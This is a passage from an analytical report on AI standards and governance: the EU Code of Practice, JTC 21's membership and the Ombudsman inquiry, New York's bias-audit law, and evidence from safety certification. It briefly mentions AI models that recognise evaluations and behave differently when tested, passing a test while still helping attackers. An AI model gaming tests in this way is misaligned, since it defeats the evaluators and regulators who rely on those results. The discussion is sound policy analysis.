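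SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* describes the forum in more detail. Hallensleben argued that European standardisation should now turn from supporting regulation to helping the market. He proposed an AI Solution Quality Index, which would rate a system for a particular use on about 20 indicators instead of passing or failing it. CESI and its partners released a new version of their benchmark suite, which covers language models and agents. They hope other countries will recognise its results.

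An employer comparing two rankers would learn more from 20 indicators than from a certificate, as long as nobody merges the indicators into a single score. Getting countries to recognize each other's results is harder. A European laboratory could more easily accept a Chinese measurement of how often a chatbot gets a date wrong than a Chinese score for harmful content, because the two legal systems differ on which political statements a chatbot should be allowed to make.

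### Why standards for general-purpose models lag

A committee can at least discuss what sensitivity a ranker needs, because its purpose is known. A language model has no fixed purpose, so the committee has no single use from which to derive a limit on errors. Getting one number in a thousand wrong hardly matters for party invitations, but it could kill someone if a hospital uses the model to copy drug doses.

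A standard for general-purpose AI could instead be based on dangers, such as how much a model helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. But there is little agreement on how to measure this. Two laboratories may give the same model different tools and different numbers of attempts, and get different results. A model that fails may succeed with a more skilled tester, so a reassuring result can be due to a weak test.

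Models also change faster than committees can write standards. A leading laboratory can release several models in the time EN 18286 took to get from public consultation to citation. A test that was difficult for models when drafting began may be trivial by the time the standard is published.

A few companies hold much of the knowledge a standards committee would need. Outside experts could not have repeated Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos 5 without the company's transcripts and access to the model. Developers have commercial reasons to keep this knowledge to themselves, and when a test concerns weapons, publishing the details could be dangerous.

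These difficulties help explain why, as of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, although the AI Act's duties for their providers had applied since August 2025.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

For now, providers in the EU can use a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with contributions from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and others the Commission designates.

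The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard exists, but it does not give the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard would. Signatories can still expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined, as did large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance another way.

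The safety chapter is organised around dangers rather than uses, and a signatory must examine at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the signatory works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with limits it set in advance, and should release the model only if every risk is acceptable. It sends its general framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

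The provider chooses the limits itself, as the ranker's provider does under the planned European standards. But the limits have to be measurable and set before the decision, so a company cannot quietly relax them when a competitor is about to release a better model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider can show that it is similarly safe to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public sees little of this, because providers have to publish summaries only if a model may be riskier than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as needed to deal with the risk.

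The Code is fairly specific about who inside a company answers for these risks, and separates four jobs:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to an independent body.
- Senior executives own the risks and can pass parts of the work to managers, such as the head of a research team.
- Another executive, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not also run research or product development.
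- Internal auditors or outside assessors check whether the arrangements are adequate and report to those responsible for oversight.

The separation in the third job is valuable because an executive under pressure to release a model in March is badly placed to decide whether the February tests were good enough. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, tell employees about its whistleblower policy, and not retaliate against anyone who takes concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

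The transparency chapter also matters to smaller companies. If the ranker's provider builds its product on a signatory's language model, the provider is entitled to documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. It can also request further information it needs to comply with the Act, which the signatory has 14 days to supply.

### The laboratories' own frameworks

Several leading laboratories had written safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In general, the company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and sets out which safeguards it will add if a model has it. For example, a model that could give a novice serious help making a biological weapon might need stronger filters and better protection against theft.

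The Code builds on this practice by requiring signatories to have such a framework and to notify the AI Office of it. The Code and the frameworks can both be updated much faster than a standard. But a laboratory can rewrite its own framework when a limit becomes inconvenient, and each laboratory defines capabilities differently. A model below one company's threshold could exceed another's, and customers have no common scale for comparison.

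### Standardise now or wait

SESEC reports objections to the Chinese plan for a mandatory agent standard. Critics say that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation if they come too early.

Supporters of early standards can reply that, until a standard exists, developers will use weak methods anyway, and each company will choose its own. A standard could spread Anthropic's new rule on sealed test environments to companies that have not yet had such an accident. Some choices also become expensive to reverse. Once thousands of websites support incompatible ways of identifying agents, few owners will want to pay for a change. NIST gives the risk of fragmentation as a reason for its initiative.

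Those who would rather wait worry that a standard would give authority to a poor method. A 2027 standard might, for example, use 300 fixed requests to test whether a model will help with cyberattacks. Developers would train against similar requests, auditors would learn to check that the test had been run, and a model that recognised the test could pass and still help real attackers. If the EU cited the standard, an authority that distrusted the result would also have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Standards are also slow to correct. SC 42 published its quality model for AI systems in 2023, and the revision was still a draft in June 2026.

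Each side is right about different requirements. Rules on logs, incident reports, sealed test environments, emergency shutdown and named responsibilities will probably still make sense when models are much more capable. Committees can write these rules now, and most of the draft Chinese agent standard consists of them, although it still needs a clear definition of the products it covers. Specific tests and numerical limits go out of date much sooner. They belong in documents that can be revised within months, such as the Code, and should not yet carry a presumption of conformity.

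The drawback of this division is that developers will keep setting their own limits for the most serious risks while the committees wait. The delay is worthwhile only if measurement improves in the meantime, which would require laboratories to share more about how they test their models and where the tests have failed.

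## Who writes the requirements

The people who write the requirements for trustworthy AI are part of the socio-technical context of every system they regulate. By the movement's own criteria, they should therefore be competent, honest and accountable, and outsiders should be able to check that they are. In Europe, two groups have written most of the requirements: the expert group behind the 2019 Guidelines and JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act. Critics say that industry has too much influence in both.

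### The expert group's members

In slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) counts 23 of the High-Level Expert Group's 52 members as coming from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count lobbying associations together with companies and get 26 members, half the group. The two counts are compatible only if Metzinger put the three lobbyists under academia or civil society.

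Only four members were philosophers, and none was an academic expert on data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP effectively had three seats. One belonged to SAP's own AI expert and one to DigitalEurope, a lobbying association for the technology industry. The third belonged to the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

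The Commission had asked for guidelines that practitioners could use, so it needed people who build AI systems. The company that makes the applicant-ranking system knows better than a philosopher whether its engineers can carry out a rule. But the company also benefits if the rule is weak, and far fewer people were there to represent the applicants and notice a weak rule.

### How the red lines disappeared

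Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

Metzinger says industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and refers instead to concerns and tensions that practitioners should weigh. Pachl says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but in *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) she calls the group's work balanced and denies that it favoured industry.

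This account comes mainly from members who lost the argument, and Metzinger overstates the result when he says the document has no non-negotiable principles left. The Guidelines still treat human dignity as absolute, and he acknowledges in his own slides that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The main loss was the list of named uses, because a company that scores citizens can always argue that it respects their dignity but cannot deny that it scores them.

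Members' positions also did not depend only on who employed them. Bergmann, who came from a company, helped write the red lines. A section on long-term risks, such as machines that develop their own consciousness or morality, shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it.

### Ethics washing and the later bans

Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He accuses politicians of it as well as companies. The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with him on passages that did not make it into the Guidelines. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019), he shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with the charge.

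The timetable gives the charge some support. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it paused that discussion in November 2018 because it feared not finishing the Guidelines in time. DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws, so it had no reason to object to the pause.

On the other hand, the group asked the EU to consider binding rules soon after it published the Guidelines. Many members were disappointed when the Commission presented its plans for AI in a white paper in February 2020, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. Two of the group's ethicists complained there that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Their complaint is evidence that the group did not exist only to prevent regulation.

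Lawmakers then took up much of Metzinger and Bergmann's list:

| Red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Social scoring banned since February 2025 |
| Automatic identification by face | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions; most other remote identification is high-risk |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Duty to disclose, for example, that a user is talking to a chatbot |
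| Research on autonomous weapons | None, because the Act excludes military AI |

The Guidelines therefore did not replace regulation. They may have delayed it, since the first bans began to apply almost six years after the Guidelines appeared, but nobody can know when a law would have come without them. In 2019 Metzinger himself called the text an excellent first step, and in a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre he described the basic European idea as exactly right.

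Everyone in this dispute could at least agree on who had taken part, because the members' names and employers were public, unlike those of JTC 21's members.

### Value choices in technical documents

JTC 21 has to make value choices when it writes standards, although its drafts look more technical than the Guidelines. If it specifies a measure of fairness in the standard on bias, it favours that measure over others that conflict with it. A standard on human oversight could require only that the recruiter be able to overrule the ranking, or also that she have enough time to read the CVs, which costs the employer more. Even leaving the acceptable level of risk to the provider is a value choice, because the committee is choosing who sets that level.

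Critics argue that private bodies should not make such choices alone. The choices determine how errors and burdens fall on different people, which is normally a matter for elected lawmakers and judges. The experts on the committee answer to neither voters nor job applicants, and many work for companies that will have to follow the standard. But their text gains legal force once the Commission cites it. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies.

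Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) think standards can encourage good practice, but observe that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards as evidence of respect for fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), who has long worked in standardisation, asks how anyone can translate human rights into a technical standard.

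According to Davis and Schmidt's *Standardised bias?* (2025), standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle questions about bias themselves. But if they wait for agreement among companies, unions and consumer groups with opposing interests, they may never get it, because even specialists disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The likely result is a standard that is either too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Two earlier documents that JTC 21 approved, on data and on unwanted bias, do not address the issue.

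Delegating decisions to experts is not wrong in itself. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper critical of the standards bodies, accepts that governments also delegate monetary policy to central banks. However, the public knows who runs a central bank, and parliaments can question them. Giorgi also grants that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complicated than the present one. Davis and Schmidt add that criticising lawmakers for relying on standards is much easier than suggesting something better within the system the EU has chosen.

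The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has suggested that the Commission could write common specifications for questions of safety and fundamental rights that the standards do not cover, and that a new benchmarking institute could answer those that JTC 21 avoids. Both measures would move some decisions about values to public bodies. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC calls for changes to the whole standardisation system, which it considers badly equipped for the risks that AI poses to consumers.

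### Two court rulings on private standards

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the legal status of harmonised standards. The first case began with a dispute between an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, and the company that supplied crushed stone for one of its buildings. The stone was supposed to meet a harmonised standard, and the Irish courts asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. In 2016 the Court ruled that it could, because harmonised standards have legal effects and form part of EU law. It added that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

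The second case was about free access to standards. Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards, so people may have to pay to read rules that affect them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards. As *When the technical meets the political* recounts, the Commission refused and a lower EU court agreed with it in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024, holding that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards, since people must be able to read the law.

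The European Commission applies this ruling only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal, because uncited standards have no legal effect. On that reading, a rejected job applicant can now request EN 18286, but not the draft on bias or the minutes of the meetings where experts discuss it.

As a result, the public can read the finished standard but has no record of the debate behind it. If a standard on bias omits people with career breaks, readers cannot tell whether anyone raised the subject or who opposed it.

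### Two counts of one committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and the code of conduct of CEN and CENELEC forbids participants to reveal who else took part or who they work for. To identify members for *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from online profiles for talks and conferences.

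The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later, it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It based that account on a questionnaire sent out by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness.

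| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other online sources | Questions to the experts themselves |
| People covered | 143, when the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts | The Commission gave no number |
| Result | 55% from companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

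Both methods have weaknesses. Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online because they use LinkedIn to find clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to do so. People who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot calculate its response rate because the results are on an internal platform.

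The two results may also differ because the counts treat consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory counts all 24 consultants as corporate, which leaves 65 of its 143 people, or 45%, on the other side. If just seven of those consultants had described themselves as independent in a questionnaire, the other side would have had 72 people, a majority. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire defined "independent". The membership may also have changed between the two counts.

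Consultants are hard to classify because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them. Someone who represents a small consultancy may have a large AI provider as their main client.

### Seats, votes and influence

A head count is a poor measure of influence, because national standards bodies vote on the drafts, not individual experts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". This is one person's recollection, but Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, also reports seeing an expert from one country defend a comment from a colleague at the same company in another country.

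Corporations have a clear presence in the few national bodies that publish their membership. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the corporate share of the national AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

Active members are fewer still. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Writing takes time, which large companies can pay for, and a company that already has an internal policy on AI can offer it as a first draft. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then became JTC 21's editor for quality management. According to an expert who sits on both the European and the international committee, JTC 21 still went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and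 departed from it where the AI Act required something else. The argument took more than a year, but the outcome suggests that a company doesn't always get the text it wants, even when its employee is the editor.

Microsoft employees have also regularly led at least three national delegations, and in February 2024 the committee met in the company's Dublin office. But heads of delegation must present the position their national body has agreed on, and the Commission points out that the next meeting was at a university in Bath. Meeting in a company's office is weak evidence of capture. The advantage in staff and money is a more serious problem, and the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledges it.

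EU law tries to correct the imbalance by reserving a place for four organisations, which the EU helps to fund. They can comment and take part in discussions but cannot vote. The Commission's figures in the table are annual averages for all the organisations' standardisation work, only part of which concerns AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
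| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions | €366,000 |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly follows the work from a distance | €833,000 |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |

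These organisations do substantive work. SBS leads the group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC credits ANEC with contributing to that standard from the beginning. But a small company that sells ranking software is still a provider, and it may want cheap tests as much as a large one does. The unions are closer to the interests of jobseekers, but they receive less than a quarter of what SBS does. Other organisations take part without a reserved place. One is Equinet, a network of public equality bodies whose members deal with the kind of discrimination a rejected applicant might suffer.

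One newcomer, an expert from a non-profit organisation, waited nine months for access to the committee's documents. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some working-group experts objected when the standards bodies decided to let small drafting groups finish the most delayed drafts. The chair then drew up a plan to take their concerns into account.

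### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It suggested borrowing from the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

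The European Commission had written that it was "not responsible" for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. On 26 September, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she found the Commission's position difficult to reconcile with recent case law and asked thirteen questions.

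The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it does have a central role before, during and after the drafting, but that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission would also use its own staff to assess the finished AI standards, whereas for earlier standards it had used the consultancy EY, which has people on JTC 21. Even after the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object to it.

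The Commission argued that JTC 21 needs members with industrial experience and that companies are the main users of its standards. It rejected using the rules for its own expert groups for JTC 21 because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it does not address the request for disclosure. An engineer who works for a company that makes ranking software can say so on a public list and still attend. In reply to this part of the complaint, the Commission said that it holds no information on the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It added that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC. Selling standards is part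 of that model, but nobody sells lists of members.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply but considered the issue of transparency unresolved. She pointed out that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

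The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed the importance of transparency for measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law, and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

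The Ombudsman investigated only the Commission and cleared it. The decision does not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests, and the Commission does not have to follow the Ombudsman's suggestions.

### What outsiders still cannot check

The committee is more open than most of its kind. It has a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and in 2024 its chair published an overview of several dozen pieces of work in progress. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Anyone who joins a national standards body can ask to take part earlier, although membership often costs money.

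Experts' employers, consultants' clients, agendas, minutes, early drafts and individual contributions remain confidential. The Commission cites data protection, copyright and the commercial interests of the standards bodies. Another argument for some privacy is that an expert may concede a point more easily if her employer's competitors cannot quote her. That argument supports withholding who said what in a meeting, but hardly the names of the organisations that sent people to it.

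JTC 21 does well on competence by the movement's own test, and the Commission's review makes it partly accountable. It does worst on evidence. The statement that more than half of its experts come from outside industry is precise enough to be true or false, but outsiders cannot see the answers, the response rate or the definitions behind it. An auditor would not accept such a statement from the ranker's provider. Outsiders could check it if the committee published each expert's employer and, for consultants, the clients with an interest in AI standards. The French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish who sits on their national AI committees, so data protection law evidently allows at least the publication of employers.

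## Evidence on whether standards and audits make AI safer

Supporters of Trustworthy AI assume that requirements change how companies work, that the new practices lead to better systems, and that better systems do less harm. For the applicant-ranking system, a duty to test for bias would have to make the provider run tests it would otherwise have skipped. Its engineers would then have to find and repair a fault, and the repair would have to lead to interviews for qualified people who would otherwise not have been interviewed.

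A testing requirement can fail at any step between the rule and its effect on applicants. If it makes 60% of providers test properly, half of those find and repair a serious fault, and half of the repairs change who gets an interview, the requirement helps applicants at only 15% of providers. The first step is the easiest to study because anyone can count published documents, whereas it is very hard to count the people a ranking system wrongly rejected.

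| Link | Evidence on AI | Evidence from older fields |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to changed practice | Few employers in New York published the audits that a city law requires, and some stopped using the tools. Some European start-ups began preparing for the AI Act in 2023. | Firms sometimes seek a safety certificate to improve their image. |
| Changed practice to better system | Single cases, such as the emotion recognition system that researchers in Graz assessed and then improved | A French company with a certified quality system sold dangerous breast implants. |
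| Better system to less harm | The New York studies did not measure it. | One US study estimates that a workplace safety certificate reduces injuries and illnesses by 20%, which covers the whole chain at once. |

### New York's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a direct test of whether audits make AI safer. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the four-fifths rule), but the city law sets no minimum. An employer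 with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a jobseeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates. The team counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

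These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to hide. It might also send its notices by email, or have posted its documents where the students did not find them. An outsider cannot tell which of these employers comply and which do not, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

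Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a written test could therefore decide that it needs no audit, even if another employer needs one for the same software. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

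Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Those clients had a financial reason not to publish, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while an unfavourable audit could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case.

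### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

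A good ratio can also be misleading. If a tool gives scores, the auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 7.5% for men and 2.5% for women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, and the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

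Missing data causes a similar problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In the example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. If there were also 50 applicants who did not state their sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's rate would be 40/150, or about 27%, and their impact ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that 70% could actually be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they instead resemble the applicants whose sex and race are known, the figure falls to 28%.

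Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results contained no information about how the tool treats people.

It is unclear whether the tools improved between 2023 and 2024. The researchers found reports for both years in 13 cases, but the reports often lacked version numbers, and the auditors had selected their data differently each year. A better ratio in 2024 could therefore reflect a better tool or just different data.

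Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for the required calculations at a company that sells audits, also list problems with the data, the metrics and the range of groups covered.

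### Enforcement, and what employers changed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential violations in 32 published audits in which the department had found one problem.

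The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes how the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. Results from the first two years may therefore understate what the law can do with proper enforcement.

The law changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the rules. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter who reads every CV may be fairer or less fair than a ranking tool, and no law requires an audit of her decisions.

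New York's experience is therefore evidence against one audit design more than against audits in general. The EU's AI Act avoids some of that design's weaknesses, because it places duties on the provider as well as the employer and lets authorities demand the technical documentation. But it is weaker in one respect, since it lets providers of recruitment software assess their own products, whereas New York requires an independent auditor for hiring tools.

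### Safety certificates at work

Researchers have had more time to study certification in workplace safety than in AI. OHSAS 18001 was a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001. It required firms to have certain procedures but did not limit the number of injuries. Comparing certified firms with all others would be misleading, because careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) addresses this problem by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how injuries changed in each group. It uses certification records from 1995 to 2016 and US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Suppose a certified workplace had 10 injury cases a year before certification and 7.2 afterwards, while its match went from 10 to 9. The match shows what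 would probably have happened without certification, so the estimated effect is the drop from 9 to 7.2, or 20%.

They found an effect of the same size for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. They also confirmed that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so the correction was necessary. The correction cannot remove every doubt, however. If a new manager who cares about safety applies for the certificate and also replaces the old machines, the effect of replacing them would be attributed to the certificate.

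An earlier study from Spain is less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms had more of them. Certification was more common in sectors with more accidents, perhaps because firms there are under more pressure to look safe. A survey at one point in time cannot separate the effect of certification from the danger of the work, so this result does not show that certification causes deaths. The American study can separate the two much better, so it deserves more weight.

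### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had been making breast implants with industrial silicone, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women had the implants, while FDAnews reports more than 400,000 in 68 countries.

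TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It later called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). A French court held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, ruling that it did not have to take samples or test implants on the market. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty of surveillance but must act if there are signs that a product breaks the rules (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017). The dispute returned to the French courts, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the claims of many of the women and distributors, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

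The case shows that a certified quality system gives little protection when the manufacturer deceives its auditor and nobody tests the product. An AI provider could similarly have one version of the ranker assessed and sell another. This is easier to check with software than with silicone, because an auditor can compare a digital fingerprint of the model in the test file with one taken from the employer's computers. But a match proves only that the two files are identical, and the model could still behave differently when it detects a test.

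### How far this evidence applies to AI

The 20% reduction in injuries is the best reason to think that standards for procedures can work, but the effect is probably smaller for AI than for factory work. An employer notices when a machine injures a worker, loses her labour and may have to pay compensation, whereas a provider rarely notices when its ranker wrongly rejects someone, and loses nothing unless that person complains. Ladders and presses also change more slowly than AI systems, so a procedure that prevented falls in 1998 still prevented them in 2010.

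The effect is also harder to study for AI. Viswanathan and colleagues had 22 years of certificates, as well as injury figures collected in the same way for certified and uncertified workplaces. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023, and no comparable count of AI harms covers all companies. The serious-incident reports that the AI Act will require could eventually provide one for high-risk systems, but certified providers might report more incidents just because they keep better records.

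Individual assessments provide some evidence that changes in practice lead to better systems. Forster and colleagues describe how gaps found in earlier work led developers to improve their datasets, add robustness tests and change a model's architecture. Such cases show that an assessment can lead to repairs when the people who find the faults are able and willing to fix them, though a provider close to a release date may be neither.

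### What European companies expect to pay

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations with five to about 4,000 employees, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviews give some evidence of changed practice. Growing start-ups that worked in several high-risk sectors had begun adapting to the expected standards in mid-2023, three years before the original deadline. Very young start-ups had mostly put the work off because they lacked clear dates and detailed guidance.

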